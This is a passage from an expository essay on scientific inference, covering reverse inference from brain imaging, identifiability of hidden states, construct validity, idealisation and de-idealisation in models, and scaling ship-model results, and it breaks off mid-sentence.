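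Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted Hutzler's analysis and pointed out that he himself had never called reverse inference wholly fallacious. He objected because researchers almost always use it where they don't know what to expect, and rarely have earlier data from a very similar task. Narrowing the list of candidate processes can also weaken the inference. If the only alternative to silent speech were a process that activates the area 15 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 1.3 and the posterior 0.56. Hutzler's defence works for a researcher who has good grounds for her short list and has measured how often each process on it activates the area.

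According to Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Edouard Machery argued in 2014 that reverse inference should avoid priors and compare hypotheses only by their likelihoods, meaning how probable each makes the observed activity. The idea goes back to what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the logic of support in 1965, in which evidence supports one hypothesis more than another if it is more probable under the first. Broca's area is active more than twice as often in language studies as in others, so its activity favours the hypothesis that language is involved, whatever anyone believed beforehand.

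This approach gives up the claim that the person was probably using language, and some critics think it gives up too much. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) repeats an old objection from the statistician George Barnard, that it is easy to find a rival hypothesis that fits the data better. For example, the hypothesis that something in this task was bound to activate Broca's area gives the activity a probability of 1. The activity favours this hypothesis over the language hypothesis by more than 5 to 1, but that is no reason to believe it. In *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, Tokhadze (2022) answers the charge that the approach cannot guide belief by arguing that likelihoods can at least guide comparative belief where well-founded priors are lacking.

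The hypothesis "not language" covers many processes, so the probability of the activity under this hypothesis depends on how common each process is. A likelihoodist can compare language with visual imagery, or with musical imagery, without using priors, but comparing language with everything else requires base rates. Machery's method therefore suits experiments that compare two definite theories better than it suits interpreting an unexpected patch of activity.

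### Pain and the anterior cingulate

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) is a strip of tissue on the inner surface of each half of the brain. It becomes active in studies of pain, but also in studies of self-control, conflicting responses and attention to striking events. In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) tried to determine which of these processes dACC activity reflects. They used Neurosynth, an automated database that extracts brain coordinates and frequently used words from published papers. At the time, it covered 10,903 studies, 410 of which counted as studies of pain.

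They agreed with Poldrack that it was a mistake to infer a process from activity merely because the process reliably causes that activity. They also argued that much of the confusion about the dACC arose because many papers that use the name report activity just above it, in an area concerned with movement. They chose eight evenly spaced points within the dACC and compared each point's association with the words "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience". At seven of the points, the association with "pain" was statistically significant and stronger than the association with any other word. "Conflict" reached significance at one point, and the other two words at none. They concluded that pain was the only one of these processes that researchers could reliably infer from dACC activity.

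Lieberman and Eisenberger compared *z-scores*, which give the size of an association in units of its statistical uncertainty. They preferred these to posterior probabilities because small samples are less likely to inflate z-scores. A large z-score is good evidence that an association exists, but it doesn't give the association's strength. In Poldrack's counts for Broca's area, a standard test for the gap between 19.1 and 8.5 per cent gives a z-score of about 8.5, far beyond any usual threshold, but the likelihood ratio is a weak 2.3. With ten times as many comparisons and the same percentages, the z-score would rise to about 27 and the ratio would not change.

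Yarkoni, the creator of Neurosynth, objected on these grounds within weeks. *Still not selective* (Yarkoni, 2015) displayed the association between pain and brain activity in several ways, using the same data. Neurosynth normally assumes a prior of 50 per cent for every word, so that users can compare rare words with common ones. With that prior, activity at some points gave a probability of around 85 per cent that the study was about pain. But only 3.5 per cent of the studies in the database use the word "pain". With a prior of 3.5 per cent, activity in most of the dACC gave a probability of no more than 10 per cent, and the highest values anywhere in the brain, in a different region, reached 15 to 20 per cent.

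The arithmetic is the same as for Broca's area. A posterior of 85 per cent from an even prior implies a likelihood ratio of 5.7, and that ratio raises a prior of 3.5 per cent only to 17 per cent. A more common word can reach a higher posterior with a much smaller ratio. "Motor" appears in about 18 per cent of the studies, so a ratio of 1.3 (invented for illustration) would give it a posterior of 22 per cent. Yarkoni did find that "motor" had a substantially higher posterior than "pain" throughout the dACC, although its z-scores were lower in most of the region. He concluded that reverse inference is impossible without priors.

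The next year, he and Poldrack joined Wager, Atlas and others in a formal reply, *Pain in the ACC?* (2016). They examined studies reporting activity near one of the seven points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had called selective for pain. Neurosynth listed 647 studies with activity within 8 mm of that point, and the team read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 to identify each study's topic. Of those 240, 12 per cent were about pain and half were about cognition. The team also cited recordings from single nerve cells in which only a small minority of dACC cells responded to pain.

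Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) replied in a letter, *Reply to Wager et al*, whose title includes a call for "posterior probabilities with fair priors". The request is reasonable up to a point, because the share of papers about pain depends on what scientists choose to study and how easily they can study it in a scanner, and it could be far from the share of time that people spend in pain. Yarkoni acknowledged this and thought that neither 3.5 nor 50 per cent was likely to be right. But someone who wants to know whether a particular volunteer was in pain needs a prior for that volunteer and that task. If the volunteer only looks at pictures, with nothing touching the skin, the prior might be 1 per cent, and no amount of activity in the dACC would make pain probable.

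The two camps' figures are compatible. Wager's 12 per cent, against a base rate of 3.5 per cent, means that activity at this point raised the odds of pain almost fourfold. (The comparison is rough, because the base rate comes from counting words and the 12 per cent from reading abstracts.) This association may well be stronger than the one for conflict or salience, but it still leaves pain improbable. Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish two notions of confirmation, how probable a hypothesis has become and how much its probability has risen, and note that the two can rank the same hypotheses differently. The word "selective" suggests that activity makes pain probable, which the database doesn't support.

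Calzavarini and Cevolani nevertheless think that Yarkoni was too pessimistic about reverse inference as a whole. They distinguish strong reverse inference, which presents a conclusion as justified, from weak reverse inference, which only identifies hypotheses worth testing. One of their examples is Pauli and colleagues' study of the striatum, the region in Poldrack's examples of reward. The team calculated likelihood ratios from Neurosynth and found that one part of the striatum was associated with working memory and arithmetic, functions that neuroscientists had mostly assigned to the outer layers of the brain. A ratio of 2 or 3 may be enough for deciding what to test next.

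### Decoding from a fixed list

Many laboratories now train software to recognise patterns across thousands of points in the brain instead of examining one region. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) define such *decoding* as the use of neuroimaging data to classify mental activity. Decoding is a reverse inference in which the candidate mental processes are fixed in advance. Lieberman and Eisenberger pointed out that software trained to tell painful trials from painless ones can show that the dACC helps to predict pain, but not whether pain explains dACC activity better than working memory does. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* describes one response, which is to train the software on many studies so that it has to distinguish more processes.

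A decoder's reports of pain are also less reliable where pain is rarer than it was in training. Suppose a decoder correctly classifies 85 per cent of painful trials and 85 per cent of painless ones, in an experiment with equal numbers of each. When it reports pain, it is right 85 per cent of the time. In a setting where people are in pain 5 per cent of the time, the same decoder would be right only 23 per cent of the time when it reports pain.

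Recent work on silent speech shows that restricting the list of possible words can make decoding more accurate. Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded from electrodes in the brains of people with severe paralysis while they imagined saying sentences. The decoder got between 14 and 33 per cent of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and between 26 and 54 per cent wrong with 125,000. The system combined the brain signals with a statistical model of which words tend to follow one another in English, which amounts to a prior. The researchers also knew there was a sentence to find, because the volunteers were trying to communicate. Someone who scans a person performing an unfamiliar task doesn't have such a word list or this cooperation.

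### When different states predict the same data

Two hidden states sometimes give every possible result the same probability. The likelihood ratio between them is then always 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds however much data anyone collects. Statisticians call such states *non-identifiable*.

Take a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Let k be the share of the questions to which a pupil knows the answer, and g the chance that she guesses correctly when she doesn't know. The probability that she gets a question right is

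p = k + (1 − k)g

Suppose she scores 70 per cent. Here are three of the many states that predict exactly that score:

| Share known, k | Success at guessing, g | Multiple-choice score | Score with written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 70% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 70% | 40% |

In the first row, the pupil guesses blindly when she doesn't know an answer. In the last row, she knows fewer answers but can usually rule out two of the options. Chance alone makes the score uncertain by about 4.6 percentage points on a test of 100 questions, and by about half a point on a test of 10,000. The longer test establishes precisely that p is 0.70, but all three rows still fit that result. A teacher who thought the first row three times as probable as the last before the test should still think so after 10,000 questions.

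The teacher could assume that g is 0.25 and solve for k, which gives 0.60. This is a common way to correct scores for guessing, but the result depends on the assumed value of g, and the teacher cannot tell from the scores if that value is wrong. If the pupil was ruling out two options each time, the correction overstates what she knows by half.

Changing the kind of question works better. If the pupil has to write her own answers, guessing hardly ever succeeds, and the predicted scores for the three rows are 60, 50 and 40 per cent. She is about 3,300 times as likely to get exactly 60 out of 100 right if she knows 60 per cent of the answers as if she knows 40 per cent. A hundred written questions therefore distinguish two states that 10,000 multiple-choice questions could not. This holds only if k is the same in both tests, and it may not be, because a pupil may recognise an answer that she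 could not have produced.

Brain researchers can also look for measurements that distinguish between theories. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* describes Richard Henson's strategy for doing this. Suppose two tasks use the same mental processes according to one theory, but differ in at least one process according to another. If the tasks produce different patterns of brain activity, the result favours the second theory, and researchers don't have to specify what any single region does. Henson calls this "forward inference", although it ends in a choice between theories. It relies on the assumption that a process doesn't move from one region to another between the tasks. Both theories may also be wrong, since researchers can only compare theories that somebody has thought of.

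### Inferring a trait from test scores

The meaning of k was at least clear in the pupil's case. Psychologists also test people for traits such as anxiety, reasoning ability or extraversion, which nobody can observe directly or check against an agreed standard. They call such a trait a *construct*, and they call the evidence that a test measures it *construct validity*.

The classic account of how to validate a test when no available measure is good enough to define the trait is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955). A thermometer maker can check her instrument against a better thermometer, but no such standard exists for an anxiety test. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from its place in a *nomological network*, a set of predicted relations that connect constructs with one another and with things people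 can observe. A theory of anxiety might predict that scores on the test rise before an operation, fall after a sedative, and have little to do with vocabulary. The more of these predictions succeed, especially unlikely ones, the stronger the case that the test measures anxiety as the theory conceives it.

When a prediction fails, the network doesn't show why. Cronbach and Meehl allowed for three possibilities: the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Someone defending a favourite test can always blame the theory or the experiment, just as the Swiss and Austrian surveys at first declined to blame their pendulum stands.

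Successful predictions can also mislead. Suppose two written tests of reasoning correlate at 0.60. A single trait that correlates at 0.80 with one test and 0.75 with the other would explain this exactly, because 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. But the trait could be reasoning ability or reading speed. Testing another 10,000 people would give a more precise correlation but wouldn't show which trait is responsible. A third reasoning test, given aloud and with no time limit, would help distinguish them. If the shared trait is reasoning, scores on the third test should correlate well with scores on the other two. If it is reading speed, the correlations should be close to zero. Reviewers of AI benchmarks have begun to ask for this kind of evidence.

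In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected the network as an account of what validity is. They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Their definition does not include correlation. Thunder and lightning are almost perfectly correlated, they observed, but detecting one does not measure the other. The causal condition closely resembles Boge's requirement for instruments, which the clairvoyant physicist's dial failed to meet.

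To meet the causal condition, a psychologist has to explain how the trait produces the answers. Borsboom and his colleagues cited a task in which children say which side of a balance will go down when weights are placed at various distances from the middle. Young children often compare only the number of weights. If there are three weights at distance 2 on the left and two at distance 4 on the right, the right side goes down, because 2 × 4 is more than 3 × 2, but a child who counts weights will choose the left. With three weights at distance 4 on the left and two at distance 5 on the right, she will choose the left again and be correct. The theory of how children reason predicts which problems she will get wrong, so her pattern of errors reveals the rule she is using. Her total score would not reveal the rule, because a child who guessed might get just as many right.

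Few psychological tests come with such a detailed account, and nobody has agreed on one for general traits such as intelligence. Researchers who accept Borsboom's definition therefore still have to rely on the kind of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl described. His conditions also leave the pupil's problem unsolved. Changes in her knowledge cause changes in her multiple-choice score, so the test is a valid measure of knowledge in his sense, but a score of 70 per cent is consistent with her knowing either 60 or 40 per cent of the answers.

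## Checking whether an idealisation distorts the conclusion

After inferring a state from a measurement, a scientist uses a model to work out what else follows. Some of the model's assumptions are false, so she has to decide which of its conclusions to trust. The same false assumption can be harmless for one conclusion and make another badly wrong. For example, an astronomer who treats the Earth as a point can calculate the length of the year almost exactly, but she can't calculate the tides. Her model leaves out the Earth's width, and the Moon raises tides because it pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side.

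The obvious check is to replace the false assumption with a more accurate one and recalculate, as the student did when she corrected her pendulum calculation for the wide swing. But often nobody has a more accurate assumption that is simple enough to calculate with. Philosophers disagree about what scientists should do in that case, and some doubt that scientists need to check at all.

### Reasons for idealising

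Michael Weisberg complained in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) that thirty years of writing on the subject had produced little agreement about what idealisation is or what justifies it. He proposed three kinds, and Elliott-Graves and Weisberg hold in *Idealization* (2014) that each has its own justification.

*Galilean idealisation* simplifies a problem to make it solvable, with the intention of putting the complications back later. The prospect of correction justifies the simplification. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, report Robert Batterman's remark that this is paradoxical, because it justifies an assumption by saying that someone will eventually remove it.

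*Minimalist idealisation* keeps only the causes that make a difference to the phenomenon, with no plan to add the others later. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (Rice 2018) quotes Weisberg's example of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. Theorists often assume that the molecules never collide with each other. They do collide, but a gas at low pressure behaves as if they didn't, so adding collisions would not improve the explanation. To justify the assumption, a theorist has to show that the collisions make no difference.

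In *multiple-models idealisation*, scientists keep several incompatible models of one target because no single model serves all their purposes. Nuclear physicists treat the nucleus as a drop of liquid when they estimate the energy that holds it together, and as particles arranged in shells when they explain why some nuclei are unusually stable. Each model's success at its own task justifies its use. In *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, Walmsley objects that this account misdescribes ensemble modelling, in which scientists run a group of models together. Walmsley also objects that Weisberg's minimalist kind of idealisation is "too minimal".

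The classification depends largely on the modeller's aims, which don't affect whether her conclusion is true. A modeller who plans to correct an assumption later still needs to know how much it distorts her current conclusions.

### Limits that mislead

Many idealisations take a quantity to an extreme, such as zero friction or an infinite population. Norton distinguishes an approximation, which is an inexact description of a system, from an idealisation, which is a second system that the description fits exactly. He uses geometry to show how taking a quantity to such a limit can go wrong.

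A ball of radius 1 can be lengthened by inserting a straight cylinder between its halves, which makes a capsule, or by stretching the whole ball in one direction, which makes an ellipsoid. In the table, a is the length of the capsule's straight part or half the length of the ellipsoid, and the other columns give each shape's surface area divided by its volume.

| a | Capsule | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
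| 10 | 2.118 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.013 | 2.356 |
| 1,000 | 2.001 | 2.356 |
| Value approached | 2 | 3π/4, or about 2.356 |
| Infinite cylinder | 2 | 2 |

The capsule and the ellipsoid both approach an infinite cylinder of radius 1 as a goes to infinity. The cylinder is a good idealisation of a long capsule, because the rounded ends stay the same size and have less and less effect on the ratio of surface area to volume. The ellipsoid's taper stretches along with it, so its radius halfway from the centre to the tip is 0.87 however long it gets. Replacing a long ellipsoid with an infinite cylinder therefore gives a ratio 15 per cent too low, and making the ellipsoid longer doesn't remove the error. For long ellipsoids, 3π/4 is an excellent approximation, although it isn't the ratio of any infinite shape they approach.

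When a model treats a large system as infinite, it is safer to calculate the result for larger and larger finite systems and see what it approaches than to reason about the infinite system directly. For example, a row of weights joined by springs is a simple model of a crystal. Any finite row conserves energy, but Norton shows that an infinite row can start moving with nothing to set it off. Mathematicians exclude such behaviour by imposing extra conditions on the infinite system, and they know which conditions to impose from how finite systems behave.

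### The moving nucleus of the Bohr atom

Philosophers usually trace the idea of de-idealisation to a 1985 paper by Ernan McMullin, whose main example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom. In Bohr's model, an electron circles the nucleus in one of a set of permitted orbits, and the atom emits light when the electron drops to a lower one. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, list assumptions of the model that physicists recognised as unrealistic from the start: that the nucleus stays still as if it were infinitely heavy, that the electron gives off no light while it remains in its orbit, and that relativity has no effect on the electron.

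The model gives a formula for the Rydberg constant R, which fixes the wavelengths of the light:

R = 2π²me⁴Z²/(h³c)

Here m and e are the mass and charge of the electron, h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. Z is the charge of the nucleus, 1 for hydrogen and 2 for helium. A helium atom that has lost one electron has only one left, so the formula also applies to it, and its constant should be exactly 4 times hydrogen's. According to the American Institute of Physics, the spectroscopist Alfred Fowler pointed out to Bohr that the measured ratio was 4.0016.

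Bohr then let the nucleus move. A nucleus of finite mass M and its electron both circle their common centre of mass. The equations are those of a single body circling a fixed point, provided that the electron's mass m is replaced by the *reduced mass*:

μ = mM/(m + M)

LibreTexts gives μ = 0.99946m for hydrogen, whose nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron. The helium nucleus is about 7,294 times as heavy, which gives μ = 0.99986m. The constant is proportional to μZ², so the new ratio is

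4 × 0.999863/0.999456 = 4.0016

If nuclei are treated as infinitely heavy, Bohr's model makes the Rydberg constant for ionised helium exactly 4 times that for hydrogen. An early calculation quoted in Physics Forums' *Understanding Bohr's Helium Lines* instead takes the helium nucleus to be about four times as heavy as hydrogen's and gets a ratio of 4.001635. The change is only 0.04 per cent, but spectroscopists can detect it. A ratio of exactly 4 would make one of the helium lines coincide with hydrogen's red line at 656.3 nanometres, whereas the corrected ratio puts them 0.27 nanometres apart.

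An earlier success of the model could not have exposed the false assumption that the nucleus stays still. Bohr's predicted value of R had agreed with the measured one to three figures, but letting the nucleus move changes R for hydrogen by 0.05 per cent, which affects only the fourth figure. Physicists did not know e and h precisely enough to predict that figure. Both constants cancel when one R is divided by the other, so the ratio is a much more precise test. The correction also had no adjustable number, since the masses came from other experiments.

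McMullin takes success of this kind as evidence that the original model had "a relatively good fit to the real structure" of the atom. That claim is too strong if it covers the whole model. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity and predicted the fine splitting of hydrogen's lines, but other discrepancies persisted through many refinements. Luo and Chua cite these discrepancies as a major reason physicists gave up on the model even before they had Schrödinger's. Quantum mechanics has no electron orbits, but its formula for hydrogen contains the same reduced mass, so the ratio of 4.0016 survived. Letting the nucleus move tested whether one conclusion depended on one false assumption, and it gave no reason to believe that the electron follows an orbit.

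### Objections to de-idealisation

Knuuttila and Morgan think philosophers have misunderstood how scientists build models. Their examples come from economics, where modellers build something small enough to experiment on rather than removing things from a full description. If modellers did begin with a full description, they could simply put back what they had removed. In the models economists build, the phrase "other things being equal" hides several assumptions. Marcel Boumans separates three: some causes are absent, others are present but too weak to matter, and others are present but constant.

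Adding an omitted cause to a model can change the rest of the model. Suppose an economist relates the sales of bread to its price alone, using figures from a decade in which prices and wages rose together. Her estimate of the effect of price will include some of the effect of wages, so if she adds wages as a separate cause, she has to estimate the effect of price again. Knuuttila and Morgan call this "recomposing" the model. They write that de-idealisation can also involve changing the mathematics, making abstract concepts concrete, and fitting the model to a particular situation. By the end the economist may have a new model, and if its conclusion differs from the old one's, she can't easily attribute the difference to any single assumption.

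Luo and Chua also answer two critics who doubt that de-idealisation is needed. Angela Potochnik holds that idealisations in science are rampant and unchecked. Scientists often don't want to remove them, and make little effort to show that everything they left out was unimportant. Alisa Bokulich argues that the Bohr atom explains hydrogen's spectrum even though nobody can turn it into the quantum-mechanical atom by correcting its assumptions one at a time.

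Rice's objection is the most far-reaching. He argues that many models are false throughout and cannot be divided into accurate parts and harmless distortions, a view he developed further in a second paper, *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (2019). One of his examples is a model of eiders, sea ducks that winter in the Arctic and dive for mussels. They dive most at the beginning and end of each foraging period, when the current is strong and diving yields the least net energy. Heath and colleagues (2010) modelled a 372-minute tidal cycle in one-minute steps. At each step a duck could rest on the water, dive or climb onto the ice, and the model tracked its stomach contents and energy stores. The schedule that gained the most energy matched the ducks' behaviour better than predictions based only on the time available or only on the net energy from each dive. Considering digestion and the tides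 together explained the odd timing.

To treat this schedule as a product of natural selection, biologists usually assume that the population is infinite and reproduces asexually, that offspring are identical to their parents, and that selection never changes. Rice points out that these assumptions misrepresent selection, the process that is supposed to explain the schedule. The mathematics also depends on them, so biologists can't drop them and keep the result.

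His objection seems to me to run two conclusions together, or at least it does not bear equally on both.

The energy calculation contains no population at all. It compares diving schedules for one duck, and Heath's team tested it against real ducks. The infinite population matters only to the further claim that selection produced the behaviour, and biologists can check that assumption by itself. In the Moran model, a standard model of a finite population, two strategies compete until one has replaced the other. If they start out equally common among N animals, and one has r times the fitness of the other, the fitter one wins with probability

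1/(1 + r^(−N/2))

In an infinite population, the fitter type is certain to take over. With a fitness advantage of 1 per cent, the probability is 99.3 per cent among 1,000 animals but only 52 per cent among 20. The idealisation is therefore safe for a large flock but not for a tiny one. This check doesn't fully answer Rice, because several false assumptions may have a joint effect that changing them one at a time wouldn't reveal.

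### Comparing a model with something less idealised

Luo and Chua accept that nobody can restore a full description of the target, because nobody has one, but they argue that checking an idealisation doesn't require it. McMullin himself wrote of adding complications "gradually", and the Bohr model of the atom was still badly wrong about electrons even with a moving nucleus. A model gains support when it comes close to something more realistic in the respects that matter for the purpose at hand. Luo and Chua describe three procedures for showing that a model is close in this way.

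The first procedure stays *within a family of models* and varies a number. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. Van der Waals's equation has one constant, a, for their attraction and another, b, for their size:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Setting a and b to zero gives the ideal gas law, so we can use the equation to check when the idealisation is safe. The table gives the pressure of one mole of carbon dioxide in bars, calculated with the standard constants a = 3.64 and b = 0.0427 (in litres, bars and moles).

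| Volume and temperature | Ideal gas | With molecular size only | With size and attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres, 300 K | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| 0.5 litres, 300 K | 49.9 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| 0.5 litres, 1,025 K | 170.4 | 186.4 | 171.8 |

At 25 litres the ideal gas law is off by less than half a per cent. At half a litre and room temperature its prediction is 25 per cent too high, and correcting for molecular size alone makes it worse. In the last row the ideal law is again within 1 per cent, but only because two errors of about 9 per cent cancel. A chemist who concluded from that agreement that molecules have no appreciable size would be wrong. This is a mild version of the problem that Rice, and Knuuttila and Morgan, describe, and the chemist can deal with it here by varying both constants together. Van der Waals's equation is also inaccurate, but it is closer to real gases than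 the ideal law is.

The second procedure compares *different families of models* when no single number connects the idealised model to a better one. The first models of black holes were exact solutions of Einstein's equations for perfectly symmetrical objects. They contained singularities, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite, and physicists long suspected that the perfect symmetry had produced them. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved theorems showing that singularities occur even without this symmetry, assuming that energy density is never negative, that nothing can travel into its own past, and that a region exists from which even outgoing light is drawn inwards. Later work showed that such regions can form from quite general starting conditions.

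These theorems establish that some paths through space and time come to an end. This differs somewhat from the original conclusion, because curvature need not become infinite where a path ends. Luo and Chua call the two ideas "conceptually continuous" and admit that neither always implies the other. All the models also rest on general relativity, so their agreement shows that singularities don't depend on symmetry, but not that they would survive in a better theory of gravity.

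The better model can come from another subject. Physicists can define the energy of gravitational waves precisely only in a space that is perfectly flat at infinity. Gomes and Rovelli (2024) argue that the relevant quantity hardly changes at a large but finite distance, and that engineers rely on the same fact to calculate the energy that a distant radio antenna receives.

The third procedure is to compare the model with measurements repeatedly as it improves. Newton's theory at first gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's elliptical orbit turns. Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation a stage further and accounted for the missing half. The error was in the approximation, not in Newton's law of gravity. Luo and Chua give more weight to such a history than to a single good prediction. If each refinement shrinks the gap and the gap stays small in new settings, the modeller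 learns where the model is reliable and which refinements were worth making.

The example of the Ising model is less persuasive than it first looks. The model represents a magnet as a grid of arrows that point up or down and affect only their neighbours. Physicists also use it for the point at which a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable. In 1964 the experimental value of a number describing the pressure near that point was about 4.2. Older theories gave 3 and the Ising model gave 5.20 ± 0.15, which was only slightly closer, and the experimental value was well outside the model's stated uncertainty. The case for the model rests on later refinements and new experiments, which brought the figures together.

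McMullin distrusted corrections that fit the data but have no theory behind them. Luo and Chua reply that physicists used quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, with great success for decades before anyone explained why its calculating methods worked. That success justified using it for the kinds of prediction that experimenters had tested, but a prediction about conditions nobody can measure needs support from one of the other procedures.

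### Agreement among models with different assumptions

A modeller who can't tell which assumption is distorting the result can build several models with different false assumptions and check which results they share. The ecologist Richard Levins proposed this in 1966. He wrote that if different models lead to similar results, the result is "a robust theorem that is relatively free of the details of the model". Philosophers now call the method *robustness analysis*. Economists use it too. If a result stays the same when they replace self-interested buyers with another kind, it didn't depend on the assumption of self-interest.

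Weisberg's favourite illustration is a result of the mathematician Vito Volterra about predators and prey. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators, and suppose that fishing or poison kills both at the same rate k:

dV/dt = rV − aVP − kV

dP/dt = abVP − mP − kP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate of capture, and b the number of new predators per prey eaten. The populations balance when V = (m + k)/(ab) and P = (r − k)/a, so killing both species *increases* the number of prey and reduces the number of predators. The table shows an invented case with r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, along with two variants. In one, the habitat can hold at most 2,000 prey. In the other, crowded predators also die from interfering with one another, at a rate of 0.02P².

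| Model | Prey and predators, k = 0 | Prey and predators, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic equations | 500 and 100 | 600 and 90 |
| Limited habitat for prey | 500 and 75 | 600 and 60 |
| Predators interfere with one another | 2,500 and 100 | 2,400 and 90 |

In all three models, poison makes the prey more numerous relative to the predators. The prey population itself increases only in the first two, and that increase depends on their shared assumption that predators never get in each other's way. An ecologist who had tried only those two models might have called the increase a robust theorem.

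In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised a general objection to treating agreement among models as evidence. If one of the models is known to be true, whatever they all agree on is also true. But if every model is false, their agreement may come from something they share rather than from anything in the world. If a shared false assumption would produce the agreement whether or not the conclusion is true, then in Bayesian terms the agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. It is therefore no evidence for the conclusion, however many models share the assumption.

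In his reply, Weisberg gives robustness analysis a more modest aim. The ecologist looks for the structure that the agreeing models share and concludes that if a system has this structure and nothing else interferes, the result follows. She then needs separate evidence that the real system has the structure, for example from watching whether predators interfere with one another. This answers Orzack and Sober, but Weisberg has to admit that agreement alone gives her information only about the models. Agreement is most informative when she has deliberately varied the assumption she trusts least.

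### Appealing to universality

Some models succeed although almost nothing in them resembles the target. In the lattice gas described by Rice, point particles sit on a hexagonal grid and hop to a neighbouring point at each time step. When particles meet with zero total momentum, they turn through 60 degrees and move on. No liquid works like this, but simulating many of these particles on a computer reproduces many of the large-scale patterns in flowing liquids. Batterman and Rice (2014) explained this success by *universality*, the fact that very different systems can share large-scale behaviour that hardly depends on what they are made of. Systems that share such behaviour form a universality class.

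Physicists use a method called renormalisation to explain why the details of a substance don't matter to phase transitions, such as the change from liquid to vapour. They repeatedly redescribe the system in coarser units, merging small groups of particles into one, and find that most differences between substances disappear. Rice and Batterman hold that the method needs an infinite number of particles, since only an infinite system has a perfectly sharp transition. If they are right, nobody can remove the false assumption that the system is infinite.

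Norton disagrees, because each redescription replaces a finite number of particles with a smaller finite number and makes no sense for an infinite number. The sharp transition is a limit that finite systems approach, like the 3π/4 of the ellipsoids. He illustrates this with the curve (x/L)^(2n), which is smooth for every whole number n. When n is 100, its height is less than a billionth at x = 0.9L and about 190 million at x = 1.1L, so it rises almost vertically but stays finite and continuous. Real water contains finitely many molecules, and its boiling only looks perfectly abrupt. Norton has the better argument here, because physicists can use the limit as an approximation without supposing that an infinite body of water resembles the water in a kettle.

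An appeal to universality needs evidence, whichever of them is right about infinity. Rice requires the behaviour to be universal across a class of systems that includes both the model and the target. The strongest evidence is a proof whose conditions we can check. For example, the central limit theorem explains why sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve, whatever the quantities are. If the quantities aren't independent, results that rely on averaging can fail. The average of 100 independent quantities, each with a standard deviation of 10, has a standard deviation of 1. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is 3.3, and adding more quantities will never bring it below about 3.2.

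The evidence is thinner in Rice's newest example, the ponds of meltwater that form on Arctic sea ice. Hohenegger and colleagues (2012) found that the relation between a pond's area and its perimeter changes at about 100 square metres. Among smaller ponds, one with four times the area of another has about twice the perimeter, as it would if they all had the same simple shape. Larger ponds are more convoluted, and one with four times the area of another has about four times the perimeter. The same change appeared across hundreds of thousands of observed and simulated ponds. Rice concludes that the ponds belong to a known universality class, which would justify studying them with mathematics developed for other phase transitions.

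Kenneth Golden, one of the researchers, wrote more cautiously that it is "natural" to ask whether the ponds have universal features. The data establish that the curve bends, but the bend could have many causes, including the way small ponds merge as they grow. Better evidence would be a calculation showing that the details of melting don't affect the pattern, or a successful prediction of a property that wasn't used to classify the ponds, such as how much sunlight the ice reflects.

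## Translating a result in the model into a claim about the real system

Even when a model's false assumptions pass every check, its result may be true only of the model. Suppose a shipbuilder tows a 4-metre hull through a tank and measures a resistance of 35 newtons, so that she can choose an engine for a ship 25 times as long. The ship's resistance would be roughly 390,000 newtons. If she simply multiplied 35 by 25, she would get about 880 newtons and choose an engine so weak that the ship would barely move.

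In *Scientific Representation* (2022), Nguyen and Frigg use the term *key* for the rule that turns a feature of a model into a feature claimed of the target. For example, a traveller can't tell from the colour alone that the light blue line on the London Underground map stands for the Victoria line, so she needs the map's key. A wrong key produces wrong claims even when every measurement on the model is right, so the key needs its own evidence.

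### From a towed hull to a full-size ship

The shipbuilder's key goes back to William Froude, a nineteenth-century British engineer. Froude realised that a ship's resistance comes mainly from friction between hull and water and from making waves. These two parts change differently with size, so the shipbuilder has to separate them before scaling either one.

The model is towed at the speed at which it makes the same pattern of waves as the ship. The patterns match when the ship and model have the same *Froude number*, V/√(gL), where V is speed, L is length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Their speeds must therefore be in the ratio of the square roots of their lengths. For example, if a 100-metre ship is to travel at 10 metres per second, a 4-metre model should be towed at 2 metres per second, giving both a Froude number of 0.32.

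Friction depends on a different quantity, the *Reynolds number*, VL/ν, where ν measures how strongly the fluid resists flowing. In fresh water at 15 °C, it is about 7 million for the model and 877 million for the ship. To match the ship's Reynolds number, the model would have to move at 250 metres per second, but its waves would then no longer match the ship's, so no towing speed in water matches both numbers.

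The shipbuilder therefore calculates the friction. Froude's own formula, as Nguyen and Frigg give it, was R = fSV^1.825, where S is the wetted area of the hull and f depends on its length and roughness. A later formula is the line that the International Towing Tank Conference (ITTC) adopted in 1957:

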